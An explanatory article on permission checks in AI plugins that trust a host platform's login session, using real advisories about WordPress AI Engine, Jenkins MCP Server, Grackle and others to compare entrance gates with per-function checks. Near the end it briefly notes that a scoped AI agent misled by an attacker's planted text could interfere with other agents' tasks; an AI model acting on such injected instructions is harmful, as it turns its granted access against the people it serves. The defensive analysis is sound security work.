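# Permission checks inside AI plugins that trust a host platform's login session

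## What a login session tells a plugin, and what it does not

Many web applications let outside developers add functions to them. WordPress, which runs websites, Jenkins, which builds and tests software automatically, and Mattermost, a workplace chat system, all accept plugins. Users log in to these applications, called host platforms, and the added code runs inside them. An extension is any such added code, whether its developers call it a plugin, a module or a tool server. Many recent extensions connect the host platform to an AI model, so that a chatbot can answer a site's visitors or an AI agent can edit its pages.

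An AI plugin that trusts its host platform often has no login of its own. The host has already asked for a password and opened a session, which is its record that a browser or client has logged in as a given user. The plugin relies on that record or on a token derived from it. This arrangement, called delegated session trust, saves users from entering a second password and developers from writing a good deal of code that is easy to get wrong.

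A login identifies the caller (authentication) but does not establish whether that caller may perform a particular action (authorisation). An extension that treats the two as the same may give access to a stranger, since on a site with open registration the caller may have just signed up. *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025), an advisory from the WordPress security firm Wordfence, describes a plugin that let any logged-in user reach functions for creating and changing accounts if the site had switched on an optional module for AI agents. This is a route to privilege escalation, which means gaining powers that one's assigned role does not include.

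### One request, from password to function

Suppose a WordPress site runs a plugin with four functions: read a post, edit a post, create a user and change a site setting. A user with the lowest role, Subscriber, logs in, and their browser then requests the create-user function.

When a user logs in, WordPress checks the username and password, opens a session and sends the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores and sends back with later requests. The cookie contains the username, an expiry time, a session token and a keyed hash, which stops anyone without the site's secret keys from altering the rest. It does not contain the user's role or a list of permissions.

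From then on the browser attaches the cookie to its requests to the site. The plugin's developer writes no code for this; according to WordPress' *Authentication*, developers "need only to have a logged-in user". When the create-user request arrives, WordPress verifies the hash, looks up the session, finds the matching account and makes it the current user for the rest of the request. This completes authentication, and WordPress then hands the request to whatever plugin code has registered for that address.

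A function should check authorisation before it does anything else. MITRE's *CWE-863*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines authorisation as determining whether a user of known identity can access a given resource, based on the user's privileges and any permissions that apply to the resource. In WordPress, this can take one line that calls current_user_can() with the name of a permission and returns true or false. A plugin that calls is_user_logged_in() instead gets true for both the Subscriber and the Administrator. The session leads to the account, and the account record lists the role, so the plugin could easily have refused correctly if its code had used that information.

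### Why an anti-forgery token is not a permission

Browsers attach cookies automatically, so a login cookie may go out with a request triggered by a page on another site. This is called cross-site request forgery. WordPress' *Nonces* describes a disguised link on a third-party page, through which the browser of a user allowed to delete posts sends a delete request. The browser includes the login cookie, and WordPress treats the request as valid. A permission check does not prevent this, because the victim has permission to delete posts.

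WordPress defends against forged requests with a token it calls a nonce, short for "number used once". Despite the name, its documentation describes the nonce as a hash of letters and numbers that works repeatedly until it expires, by default after between 12 and 24 hours. The hash's inputs include the user's ID and session token (WordPress, 2023), the name of the action and the current time period. WordPress places the nonce in pages it serves to the user, and the user's browser sends it back with the request. A page on another site ordinarily cannot read the nonce, so a forged request arrives without it.

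Scripts call a WordPress site's functions through its REST API. If a request to this API carries a valid login cookie but no nonce, WordPress sets the current user to 0 and treats the request as anonymous.

A valid nonce is therefore evidence that the request came from a page that the site served to this user. It bears on whether the user meant to send the request, not on whether the user is allowed to perform the action. A Subscriber with a valid nonce can deliberately send a request to create an administrator account. The documentation warns that nonces "should never be relied on for authentication, authorization, or access control" and directs developers to use current_user_can() instead. Wordfence's *Authorization vs. Intent* (2023) likewise says that code should separately verify that the requester may perform the action and that the requester intended it.

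A nonce check at the start of a function rejects forged requests and requests from stale pages. This makes the function look protected, so a reviewer may well move on without looking for a permission check.

### Roles, permissions and three levels of check

A role is a named set of permissions, which WordPress calls capabilities. WordPress' *Roles and Capabilities* lists six default roles, from Super Admin down to Subscriber, and notes that a site can add roles or remove the default ones. According to an archived WordPress article of the same title, a Subscriber has only the "read" capability, an Editor can publish and manage posts, including those of other users, and an Administrator has all the administration features of a single site. The article also cautions against treating one role as senior to another, since roles describe responsibilities. If a site rearranges its roles, a check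 for a capability still works, but a check for a role's name may not.

The example site needs only three roles. Subscribers may only read, Editors may read and edit, and Administrators may use all four functions, so on this site each role includes the permissions of the one before it.

| Role | Read post | Edit post | Create user | Change setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | succeed | fail | fail | fail |
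| Editor | succeed | succeed | fail | fail |
| Administrator | succeed | succeed | succeed | succeed |

Of the 12 pairs of role and function in the table, 7 should succeed and 5 should fail. If the plugin checks only that the user is logged in, all 12 succeed. Users who stay within their permissions notice no problem, so the fault shows up only when someone tries one of the 5 pairs that should fail. A developer who tests the plugin as an Administrator will never see the fault, because Administrators are allowed to use every function.

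The table describes function-level checks, which test whether a role may use a function at all. Real permissions are often more specific. In WordPress, for example, users with the Author role can publish and manage their own posts but not other people's. An Author should pass the function-level check on "edit post" but still be refused on most of the site's posts. That requires an object-level check, which tests whether the caller may use the function on a particular post, job, file or thread.

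MITRE's *CWE-862* illustrates a missing object-level check with a bulletin board that has private messages. The program verifies the user's name and password, then displays the message whose number is in the request. It never checks that the message is addressed to that user, so any member can read any other member's mail. MITRE proposes adding that check.

An argument-level check tests the other values that a caller passes to a function, such as the amount of a payment or the account it goes to. On the example site, the create-user function takes the new account's role as a value. The owner might want a membership secretary to be able to create Subscribers but not Administrators. A function-level check cannot enforce that rule because the secretary is allowed to use the function, and an object-level check cannot enforce it because the account does not exist yet. Objects and arguments overlap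 a little, since the number of a post is also a value in the request, but the distinction is useful because code can get one right and the other wrong. A plugin could handle all 12 pairs correctly and still let an Author rewrite a colleague's article.

### What the catalogues call the fault

Both of those entries come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list that MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains. CWE-862, missing authorisation, covers software that does not check authorisation when someone tries to access a resource or perform an action. CWE-863, incorrect authorisation, covers software that performs the check incorrectly.

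AI extensions appear under both numbers. MITRE's examples of missing authorisation include two WordPress plugins. One, a chatbot plugin, exposed an API key, a secret credential for calling another service, because one of its addresses had no authorisation check. The other, an AI-enabled plugin, let callers change whether posts were public because one function lacked a capability check. MITRE's examples of incorrect authorisation include a platform for building applications on language models, where users who were not administrators could switch apps on and off. MITRE also illustrates incorrect authorisation with an invented medical-records program that reads the user's role from a cookie. The program checks the role, but users can edit the cookie in their own browser. WordPress avoids that mistake by looking up the role in its own database.

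MITRE labels missing authorisation "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning technology, but this is an editor's label, not a measured rate, so it should carry little weight. MITRE's entry more helpfully explains that the weakness may arise when developers move a single-user application into a multi-user setting. A tool that someone wrote for their own site, where only the owner had an account, fits that description well once it runs on a site with open registration.

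A plugin that tests only for a login is hard to assign to either of the two numbers. It does perform a check, but it checks only authentication, so authorisation can be read as missing altogether. Wordfence took this view of the AI Engine fault, attributing it to a missing capability check.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the main security risks in web software, includes broken function level authorisation as API5 in its 2023 list for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. PlainID, a vendor of authorisation software, repeats OWASP's explanation that such flaws tend to come from complicated role hierarchies and an unclear separation between administrative and ordinary functions. The summary in *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* describes a typical form, in which developers rely on the client application to hide administrative functions,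 but ordinary users who find the address can call them anyway. For example, leaving the "create user" button off a Subscriber's screen does not stop the Subscriber from calling that function directly. The summary recommends default deny, which means that software refuses a call unless a rule expressly allows it.

OWASP ranks the object-level fault first, as API1, broken object level authorisation. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, attributes it to checks that cover only access to the function. Unlike CWE numbers, OWASP's category names show which level of check is missing. MITRE lists its bulletin board example, an object-level failure, under CWE-862, which also covers a plugin with no function-level check, so counting vulnerabilities by CWE number lumps the two together.

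### The confused deputy

A plugin can create an administrator account for a Subscriber only because the plugin itself has the power to create them. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's staff had set up a compiler to collect statistics on its own use, and they gave it permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save them. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were also in the compiler's home directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

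Hardy finds the obvious remedies inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse to write to the whole directory, but some users might have legitimate access to it. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody else gave the compiler its licence. Hardy argues that the fundamental problem is that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to state which of them a given action should rest on.

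Tymshare's first repair was a system call with which a program could switch between the two. It worked for this case, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules kept growing. Hardy preferred what operating-system designers call a capability: a single reference that both identifies a file and carries the authority to write to it. A user who can hand over only such references cannot direct the compiler to a file that is off limits to the user. (WordPress uses the same word for something much plainer, a named permission in a role.)

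The WordPress plugin is in the same position as the compiler. It runs with the site's own access to the database but acts for a caller who may have almost no rights. The core WordPress function that inserts a new account does not check who the current user is, so plugin code that calls it can create an account even if the caller isn't allowed to. The developer limits the action to the caller's authority by calling current_user_can() first. This is close to the fix that Hardy found unsatisfactory, and it has the same drawback that the programmer must remember it every time. If they forget, the plugin acts with the site's authority instead of the caller's.

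### How a session becomes a token

A cookie stays in the browser, and an AI application is usually a separate program, so it needs another credential to present. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now the common way to handle this. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 as a standard by which AI applications list and call functions that a server offers. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and Anthropic's directory listed over 950 servers.

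According to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), an AI application contains one or more clients, each connected to one server, and the server offers tools, which are functions that the language model can call. The example plugin could act as a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server and offer its four functions as tools. The protocol's documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

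MCP documents use "host" for the AI application, but here "host platform" means the application that the plugin extends, in this case WordPress. MCP also had its own "sessions", which tied a client to a server across several calls. The July 2026 revision removed them (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but this did not affect the host platform's login session.

The client obtains its credential through OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act for a user on another without being given the user's password. In the Model Context Protocol's version, the client first calls the server with no credential. The server rejects the request and directs the client to an authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, which may be part of the host platform. The client then opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser. If the user is already logged in, the browser sends the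 session cookie, and the user sees a page asking whether this AI application may act on their behalf. If the user approves, the authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to every later request.

This is a bearer token, so whoever holds it can use it. It may carry scopes, which are labels that name what the token may be used for. WordPress also has a simpler route for outside programs. Since version 5.6, a user's profile page has had an option to generate a password for one application, which the program sends with its requests.

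Either route turns a login into a credential that software can hold after the browser has closed. The plugin can still use it to identify the user making the call. OAuth also provides evidence that the user agreed to let the AI application act, but a Subscriber can approve this as easily as an Administrator, and users cannot consent to the use of powers they do not have. If the plugin accepts any valid token for all four tools, it gets the same 5 pairs wrong as with the cookie. Shen and colleagues include "Privilege Escalation & Confused Deputy" among their 38 threats to MCP systems, and MCP makes authorisation optional.

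### Four places for the decision

After the cookie or token arrives and before the function runs, code has to allow 7 of the 12 pairs and refuse the other 5. Developers can put a single check at the plugin's entrance that applies the same test to every request, whichever function it is for. They can write a check inside each function. They can use a shared layer that intercepts every call and compares the caller and the function with a set of rules before anything runs. Or they can have the authorisation server write the permission into the token, so that the plugin can read there which functions the caller may use.

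## One check at the plugin's entrance

A gate is a single function that runs before any of the plugin's other functions and either lets a request through or ends it. A WordPress plugin can use a permission callback as its gate by naming the same callback for every address it registers in the REST API. WordPress calls that function first and rejects the request if it returns false.

The main advantage of a single check at the entrance is that a person can review it. AI Engine, the WordPress plugin whose privilege escalation fault Wordfence reported in 2025, registered three routes for AI agents that spring. In the code that Wordfence printed, all three routes call the same permission check, whose body is two lines long. A reviewer can read those lines carefully and then confirm that every route uses them. By October 2026, the plugin's MCP server offered more than fifty tools, according to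 its page in the WordPress directory (*AI Engine*, 2026). If each tool's function had its own check, the reviewer would have to inspect more than fifty of them, because finding some correct would not show that the rest were.

A gate on the route also covers new tools from their first release. AI Engine's *Changelog* (2026) lists a module for running database queries, added on 30 January 2026, and 25 tools for managing an online shop, added a week later. Developers who add tools at that pace will probably forget a permission check eventually.

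A single check at the entrance works particularly well for tools that hardly anyone below Administrator has a reason to use, such as those that query a site's whole database or install plugins. For these tools, one test of the caller's role is enough, and spreading it over many functions would only create more chances to get it wrong.

### The gate on the example site

The example plugin has 12 role-function pairs, of which 7 should succeed and 5 should fail. A single check at the entrance can require a login, at least the Editor role, or the Administrator role.

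| Gate lets in | Decided correctly | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone logged in | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Editors and Administrators | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Administrators only | 9 | 0 | 3 |

The "administrator only" gate stops all 5 forbidden pairs that a "logged in" gate lets through, but it also blocks 3 legitimate pairs: a Subscriber reading a post, an Editor reading a post, and an Editor editing a post.

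A gate that checks only the role can get at most 9 of the 12 role-function pairs right, because it must give each role the same answer for all four functions. Refusing Subscribers everything gets 3 of their 4 pairs right, either answer for Editors gets 2 of 4, and allowing Administrators everything gets all 4. The "administrator only" gate and the middle one both score 9, so the developer has to choose which mistakes to accept. People complain about wrong refusals, so the developer hears about them, but wrong permissions go unnoticed until someone abuses them. This is a good reason to prefer the "administrator only" gate.

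If the plugin offers only the create-user and change-setting functions, an "administrator only" check at its entrance decides all 6 remaining pairs correctly.

### A default of "logged in"

AI Engine, a plugin from Jordy Meow's company Meow Apps, adds chatbots and writing tools to WordPress. Its July 2025 readme, *AI Engine*, dates the plugin's support for MCP to 30 April 2025 and describes it as a beta feature. Three weeks after MCP support arrived, Wordfence found the fault now known as CVE-2025-5071. (CVE numbers identify individual vulnerabilities, while CWE numbers identify types.) The fault affected versions 2.8.0 to 2.8.3, and Wordfence rated its severity 8.8 out of 10.

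The gate's first line called is_user_logged_in(), and its second passed the result through a filter, a WordPress mechanism that lets other code replace a value. If a site's owner set a secret bearer token for AI agents, the plugin attached a token check to that filter. The check returned true if a request carried the right token. If the request carried no token, the check returned the value it had received, which was already true for a logged-in user. The printed code treats a wrong token the same way. Every Subscriber on the site could therefore still get in, though an owner who set a token may well have believed that only its holder could.

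More than 100,000 sites had the plugin installed, but the fault was critical only on those whose owners had switched on the developer tools and then the MCP module, both off by default. Wordfence does not estimate how many had done so.

Version 2.8.4, released on 18 June 2025, introduced a coarse form of default deny. It replaced the login test with a test for the Administrator role. If the owner had set a token, the token check now also refused requests with a missing or invalid one.

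### How a Subscriber became an Administrator

A Subscriber who got past this check could edit or delete other people's posts and comments. The user-management functions were far more dangerous, because AI Engine's tool for updating users could change the role that WordPress stores for an account. A Subscriber could use it on their own account to become an Administrator. Wordfence's *AI Engine 2.8.0* (2025), the entry in the company's vulnerability database, lists two more tools that could lead to the same result, one that created users and one that changed site options.

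Once a Subscriber has become an Administrator, the account passes even well-written permission checks in WordPress and every other plugin on the site, because the database records it as an Administrator. An Administrator can also upload plugins and themes containing code that runs on the server. Updating AI Engine prevents other Subscribers from gaining the role this way but doesn't demote those who already have it, so an owner who had the module switched on also needs to review the site's list of administrators.

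Of the 5 wrong pairs on the example site, the Subscriber's access to "create user" therefore matters most if that function accepts any role for the new account. The caller could then create an account with a more powerful role and use it to reach everything else.

Such functions are the best argument for a strict gate, because a developer who must write fifty separate checks may forget the one on the tool that edits accounts. They also make a mistake in the gate more serious. One wrong line in AI Engine exposed every tool, whereas a missing check inside the comment tool would have exposed only comments.

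### A second kind of token

AI Engine's 2025 bearer token belonged to the site. When a request carried the token in the usual header, the plugin set the current user to an administrator, regardless of who sent it. This was defensible as long as only an administrator could give out the token. An OAuth token, however, belongs to the user who approved the AI application, and that user may be a Subscriber.

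According to its changelog, AI Engine added OAuth 2.1 in version 3.4.9, released on 12 May 2026, so that Claude Desktop and similar programs could connect without a shared token. Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026) describes the resulting fault, CVE-2026-8719. The plugin accepted any valid OAuth token without checking that its owner was an administrator, so a Subscriber could call administrators' tools and become an administrator. The severity score was again 8.8. The "administrator only" default of version 2.8.4 did not prevent this, because access through an OAuth token did not depend on it.

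The rule that a valid token may use everything was workable for one secret that an administrator controlled, but not once every account could obtain a token. As with Hardy's compiler, a rule that had been correct became wrong when circumstances changed.

The code that Wordfence printed from version 2.8.4, eleven months earlier, already contains an OAuth branch that makes the token's owner the current user and returns true without checking their role. The versions in between were not necessarily all open to attack. Wordfence's advisory on CVE-2026-8719 names only 3.4.9, and GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, marks other versions as unaffected by default. The branch may also have been unused for part of that time. PluginTests' *Meow MWAI Labs OAuth*, an automated listing of the plugin's code, shows one other class (a self-contained unit of code) that depended on the OAuth class in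 2.8.4 and none in 3.1.8.

According to AI Engine's changelog, version 3.5.0 requires administrator capability for both OAuth authorisation and token validation. The GCVE record links to the code change, number 3533527 in WordPress' plugin repository. The first check stops a Subscriber from obtaining a token. The second runs when someone uses a token, so it also blocks Subscribers who obtained one under 3.4.9 and administrators who later lose the role. Without it, both groups would have kept working tokens until the tokens expired or someone revoked them.

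The same release fixed a different privilege escalation, CVE-2026-27407, which required at least an Editor account. Wordfence's *AI Engine* (2026) lists all versions up to 3.4.9 as affected but does not explain how the escalation worked, so the case is little evidence for or against gates.

Meow Apps fixed CVE-2026-8719 quickly. Wordfence notified the company on the evening of 15 May, and version 3.5.0 came out the next day, four days after the faulty version. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation on 18 May, according to an assessment included in GCVE's record. Having a single check may have helped, since the developer had few places to fix, but it doesn't fully explain the speed. In 2025 Meow Apps took four weeks to fix an equally compact fault, even though it had answered Wordfence's first message within an hour.

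### How long the gate stays short

The two-line permission check of 2025 never controlled access alone, because the token check attached to its filter also decided who got in. In Wordfence's printed code, that token check grew from fewer than 20 lines to more than 70 in version 2.8.4, counting comments and logging. It could return true at three points: for an OAuth token, for the site's token in a header and for the site's token in the URL. The single check for all functions had become several checks for different kinds of credential, and each new way of connecting could repeat the old mistake.

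More faults at or near the entrance followed. Wordfence lists a cross-site request forgery fault in versions up to 3.6.5, with a severity of 8.8, that could lead to privilege escalation. The plugin matched request addresses too loosely, and the changelog for the next release, 3.6.6, lists a fix to its matching of OAuth routes. In October 2026 Wordfence published another fault, with a severity of 7.5, in versions up to 3.8.6. It involved the step where an AI application registers itself before asking for a token, and it could allow an attacker to take over an administrator's account. A role check does little against that kind of attack if the account belongs to an administrator. Meow Apps (2026) records that since version 3.8.7 the sign-in page shows where an application will send the user and warns about applications that falsely call themselves Claude or ChatGPT.

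A gate is still a reasonable choice, because an auditor can find all of the relevant code in a few files instead of looking for checks spread over fifty tools. But the gate stays two lines long only while the plugin has one entrance.

More also depends on this check now. In 2025 the MCP module was off unless an owner turned it on. By version 3.8.8, of 27 October 2026, MCP was on by default in new installations, though it stayed off on updated sites that had never stored the setting. A mistake in the check like the one in 2025 could therefore affect sites whose owners never made a decision about MCP. In November Meow Apps added "Beast Mode", a switch that gives AI agents every tool at once, including tools from future updates.

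### When the plugin gives the token away

CVE-2025-11749 had a similar result to the two earlier cases but a different cause. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) describes an option called "No-Auth URL", off by default, which puts the site's bearer token into the address that an AI application uses. WordPress publishes an index of the addresses that plugins register, unless the plugin marks them as hidden. AI Engine had not hidden these addresses, so on sites with the option switched on, anyone could read the token in the index without an account, which explains the higher severity of 9.8.

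The check worked as its developer intended when it accepted a genuine token and gave the holder administrator access. But the plugin didn't keep the token secret, which version 3.1.4 fixed by hiding the addresses from the index. The update could not make an exposed token secret again, so Wordfence told owners who had used the option to replace their tokens immediately.

Counting this case with CVE-2025-5071 and CVE-2026-8719 would overstate the evidence on missing role checks. It does show how much access can depend on one shared secret, because the plugin did not check the caller's role again after accepting the token. In November 2026, Meow Apps still offered a URL containing the token for AI applications that cannot send one in a header.

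### What an "administrator only" gate costs

Under version 3.5.0, an Editor could open a colleague's post in WordPress and correct a spelling mistake, but could not connect an AI application through OAuth to do the same thing. This is one of the 3 legitimate pairs that the strict gate blocks on the example site. An owner who wanted the Editor's AI agent to work might be tempted to promote the Editor to Administrator or share the site's bearer token, which could carry an administrator's powers. Either would remove much of the protection the gate was meant to provide. The number of owners who did so is unknown.

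The entrance check also refused some users with full permissions. In version 2.8.4, it tested for the role name "administrator". According to the *AI Engine* changelog, until version 3.6.5 (28 July 2026), the OAuth consent screen refused accounts with a custom role equivalent to Administrator, even if that role included the permission to manage the site's options. WordPress' advice to test permissions rather than role names applies to entrance checks too.

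Meow Apps loosened the arrangement in steps. Version 3.3.7, in February 2026, introduced three access levels for MCP (admin, read-write and read-only), but these have not restricted OAuth connections since version 3.7.0. Version 3.8.0, in September, added an optional setting called Editor Access, which lets Editors connect with their own accounts and work on content they could already edit in WordPress. Settings, users, plugins, themes and deletion remain limited to administrators. On the example site, this rule gives the right result for 11 of the 12 pairs and wrongly refuses only the Subscriber who wants to read a post.

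Once the plugin admits Editors, a single check at the entrance is no longer enough. Code behind it has to separate the tools Editors may use from those they may not, and in October 2026 Meow Apps was already tightening which kinds of content and files Editors could reach. This adds code to audit, and whether to accept that or refuse Editors outright depends on who uses the site. Someone who runs a site alone loses nothing by refusing them, but a newsroom with thirty editors and one administrator would find the plugin nearly useless under that rule.

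These patches show only where one developer put its permission checks, not where such checks belong in general. Meow Apps described the 2.8.4 repair in its changelog as a "Hotfix for security issues related to MCP" and gave no reason for putting the new check at the entrance, where the faulty one had been. The plugin's directory page now sets out who may do what, but a developer could enforce that policy at the entrance, in each function or in a layer between them.

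### Administrators with different powers

A strict check at the entrance also treats everyone who passes it as having the same rights. Strapi, a system for managing website content, lets administrators hold different roles with different permissions. Aikido's *strapi-plugin-magic-sessionmanager is vulnerable to Authorization Bypass* (2026) reports that this session-management plugin protected all its administrative routes only by checking that the caller had an administrator's session. The plugin had a permission of its own, but the routes never checked whether the caller's role included it. The fault affected versions 1.0.0 to 4.5.4. Version 4.5.5 fixed it, though Aikido does not describe the change. The plugin made the same mistake as AI Engine's original test, though among a smaller group of people, because it treated being logged in as an administrator as permission for everything in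 the plugin.

WordPress has a similar division. One installation can run a network of sites, each with its own Administrators, under a Network Administrator who controls them all. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75796* (2026) describes how an Administrator of one site could use AI Engine's user tools to take over any account on the network, including the Network Administrator's. The plugin did not check whether the caller was allowed to act on the target account. The flaw was present from version 2.8.0 to 3.6.0, so it remained for more than a year after Meow Apps put the administrator check at the entrance. Wordfence rates its severity at only 4.7, and an attacker had to be an Administrator already, but that requirement is not very hard to meet on a network where many customers each run their own site.

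Meow Apps fixed it in version 3.6.1 by making the user tools themselves enforce the proper permissions. In October 2026 Meow Apps fixed a similar flaw by preventing users with the Shop Manager role, which is meant for people who run an online store, from editing administrators' accounts through MCP. In both cases, whether a request should be allowed depended on whose account the caller wanted to change. A check at the plugin's entrance that applies the same test to every request cannot make that distinction.

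## A check inside every function

Meow Apps stopped one site's Administrator from taking over accounts across a WordPress network by adding permission checks to the user tools themselves. Code inside a tool can identify the account the caller wants to change. The tool's developer also knows what the tool will do to that account, while the person who maintains the plugin's entry point may not. Both are reasons to put a permission check in every function, right next to the action it protects.

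The host platform usually has suitable permissions already. Jenkins, for example, can keep separate access rules for each job (a task such as testing or releasing a program), so a user may be able to run one job, only view another and not see a third. Jenkins' developer guide, *Security*, explains that the thread handling a request carries the user's identity, and that a plugin checks this identity against the rules by calling checkPermission() on the job. The developer writes the same line whether the administrator sets the same rules for the whole server or different rules for each job.

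### The pattern in five lines

In pseudocode, a tool that starts a build might look like this:

```
function start_build(request, job_name):
    user = identify_user(request)
    job = load_job(job_name)
    if not has_permission(user, "Build", job):
        return error("You may not build this job")
    run(job)
```

The function gets the user from the host's session or token. It loads the job before checking permission, because the result depends on which job the caller named. If the user lacks permission, "return" ends the function and the job does not run. In Jenkins, checkPermission() tests for the permission and raises an exception (an error that interrupts the function) if the user lacks it. Jenkins also has hasPermission(), which only returns true or false, so the developer has to write the code that stops the function.

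Jenkins' guide tells developers to protect any function that changes something on the server, has other side effects or might reveal protected information. A developer who doesn't know which permission to require can start with Administer, the most powerful one.

On the example WordPress site, a correct check in each of the four functions gets all 12 role-function pairs right. Forgetting one check causes fewer errors than a gate that tests only for a login, which gets 5 pairs wrong. If the check is missing from "create user", Subscribers and Editors can call that function, so 2 pairs are wrong. If it is missing from "edit post", only 1 pair is wrong, though the errors are not equally dangerous.

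### Four Jenkins tools without a check

Jenkins' MCP Server plugin lets an AI application look up jobs, read build logs and start builds. According to the plugin's documentation, *MCP Server*, users generate an API token in their own Jenkins account and the AI application sends it with each request, so Jenkins knows which user is behind every call. Jenkins reports that only 0.50% of controllers, the central servers of Jenkins installations, have the plugin. But once installed, it sets up its addresses and tools without further configuration.

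In an advisory of 29 October 2025, Jenkins (2025) announced that three of the plugin's tools performed no permission check of their own. On 24 June 2026, Jenkins (2026) announced the same fault in a fourth tool, getReplayScripts (CVE-2026-57300).

| Tool | What a caller could do | Missing permission | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| getJobScm | Read a job's source-control settings | Item/Extended Read | 0.86 |
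| triggerBuild | Start a build | Item/Build | 0.86 |
| getStatus | Read the names of configured clouds | Overall/Read | 0.86 |
| getReplayScripts | Read the script of a Pipeline build | Item/Extended Read | 0.178 |

In Jenkins, an "item" is a job or a folder of jobs, and a "cloud" is a service that supplies machines to run builds. For the three tools that deal with jobs, the attacker needed an account with Item/Read, which lets a user see that a job exists and how its builds went. Jenkins rated both advisory entries medium severity. The fault in triggerBuild looks the most serious because a job may release software as well as test it, and a user who was only supposed to view such a job could start a release.

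Miggo, a security company, examined the October code change. In triggerBuild, the developers added one line that calls checkPermission() for Item/Build. In getJobScm and getStatus, they used a condition instead, so getStatus still reports the server's health but leaves out the clouds if the caller lacks the permission. Miggo reads the new condition as a test for Overall/SystemRead, a stricter permission than the one in the advisory.

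None of these repairs could protect getReplayScripts, because a check inside one function doesn't protect any other. The June fix requires Item/Extended Read, the same permission that getJobScm had failed to check in October. A search of the plugin in October for every tool that returned part of a job's configuration would have had a good chance of finding any such tool already there.

### How a new route loses the old check

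Jenkins already barred users without Item/Extended Read permission from reading a job's configuration. The rule had not changed, but the MCP tools bypassed it because the check was attached to the old way of accessing the data rather than to the data itself.

When a user opens a job's configuration in a browser, the code behind that page checks the user's permission and then reads the settings. To offer the same settings to an AI application, a developer writes a new function that finds the job by name and reads the settings directly. The new function bypasses the page's code, including its permission check. It still returns correct data, so an administrator who tests it sees nothing wrong.

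Jenkins' developers faced this problem long before MCP. Jenkins' *Restricting HTTP Access to AccessControlled Objects* describes an older practice in which the function that returned an object, such as a job, first checked the caller's permission. Every other function that returned the same object needed the same check, and "various security issues" arose where developers left it out. Jenkins now recommends attaching the check to the object, so that it applies to every web request Jenkins routes to it.

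This improvement doesn't cover MCP tools. An MCP request goes to the plugin's own address with the job's name as a value, and the tool then looks up the job in code, so Jenkins never routes the web request to the job itself. The lookup probably still checked Item/Read, since attackers needed that permission to use the job tools. That would explain why Item/Read was still enforced for MCP requests while the more specific permissions were not.

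New routes of this kind appear because people ask for them. In the Jenkins development ticket *Add McpServerExtension to Git/SCM-API Plugin*, the MCP plugin's owner reports that users wanted deeper integration with source-control data and proposes adding tools for it through another plugin. Other plugins can also replace a built-in tool with their own version under the same name. This removes any check written in the body of the original tool, leaving only the checks that the replacement's developer wrote.

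### A check that did not stop the request

A permission check protects a function only if the function stops when the check fails. Legal Hold, a Mattermost plugin, preserves messages a company may need in a legal dispute. NVD's *CVE-2026-3524 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a fault in versions up to 1.1.4. The plugin checked the caller's authorisation but carried on processing the request when the check failed, so any logged-in user could read, create, download and delete legal hold data.

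Lutra Security's *Authorization Bypass in Mattermost Legal Hold Plugin Due to Missing Return* (2026) describes a permission check that lacked a "return" statement. If the five-line example above had the same mistake, the function would report the error and then run the job anyway. Version 1.1.5 of the plugin fixed the fault, which had a severity score of 8.3.

Legal Hold checked permissions in ServeHTTP, the function that receives all of a Mattermost plugin's web requests, so one missing line left every address behind it unprotected. The same mistake can happen wherever a check only reports its result and the developer must write the code that acts on it. A plugin with a check in each function has many more such places. Throwing an exception when the check fails, as Jenkins' checkPermission() does, removes most of the risk because the function stops unless someone writes extra code to keep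 it going.

The fault is also hard to spot in review because the permission check is present, names the right permission, and returns the right result. A test could miss it too if the plugin sends an error code before running the rest of the function and the test checks only that code. For a delete function, the test should also confirm that the data still exists afterwards.

### Grackle's uneven checks

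Grackle is software for coordinating AI agents, which do tasks by calling tools. It divides the work into workspaces, and an agent with limited access, called a scoped agent, should be able to reach only its own. GitLab's *GHSA-647h-p824-99w7* (2026), an advisory from March, describes two tools for searching and reading stored knowledge that didn't check the workspace, so an agent could supply another workspace's ID and read the knowledge stored there. In the same source file, a tool for creating knowledge entries correctly replaced the supplied ID for scoped agents. Version 0.70.2 fixed the flaw, which had a severity of 9.6.

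In July the same kind of omission turned up elsewhere in Grackle. GitLab's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* (2026) reports that developers had written the authorisation checks separately for each tool, and that several tools that change data lacked the check that related tools had. A scoped agent could therefore interfere with other agents' tasks and sessions, either because someone had set it up to do so or because an attacker's planted text had misled it. OffSeq's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw*, a machine-generated summary and so a weaker source, lists five such tools, which update, delete or resume tasks and end or resume sessions.

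These omissions were serious because nothing behind the tools checked the caller again. Grackle's MCP server contacted the backend, which stores and changes the data, with a key that carried full powers. The backend accepted the key without checking which agent had made the original call. Like Hardy's compiler, the server used its own authority on behalf of callers who had much less. The July advisory scored 8.8, covered all versions up to 0.132.1, and listed no fix as of 12 July.

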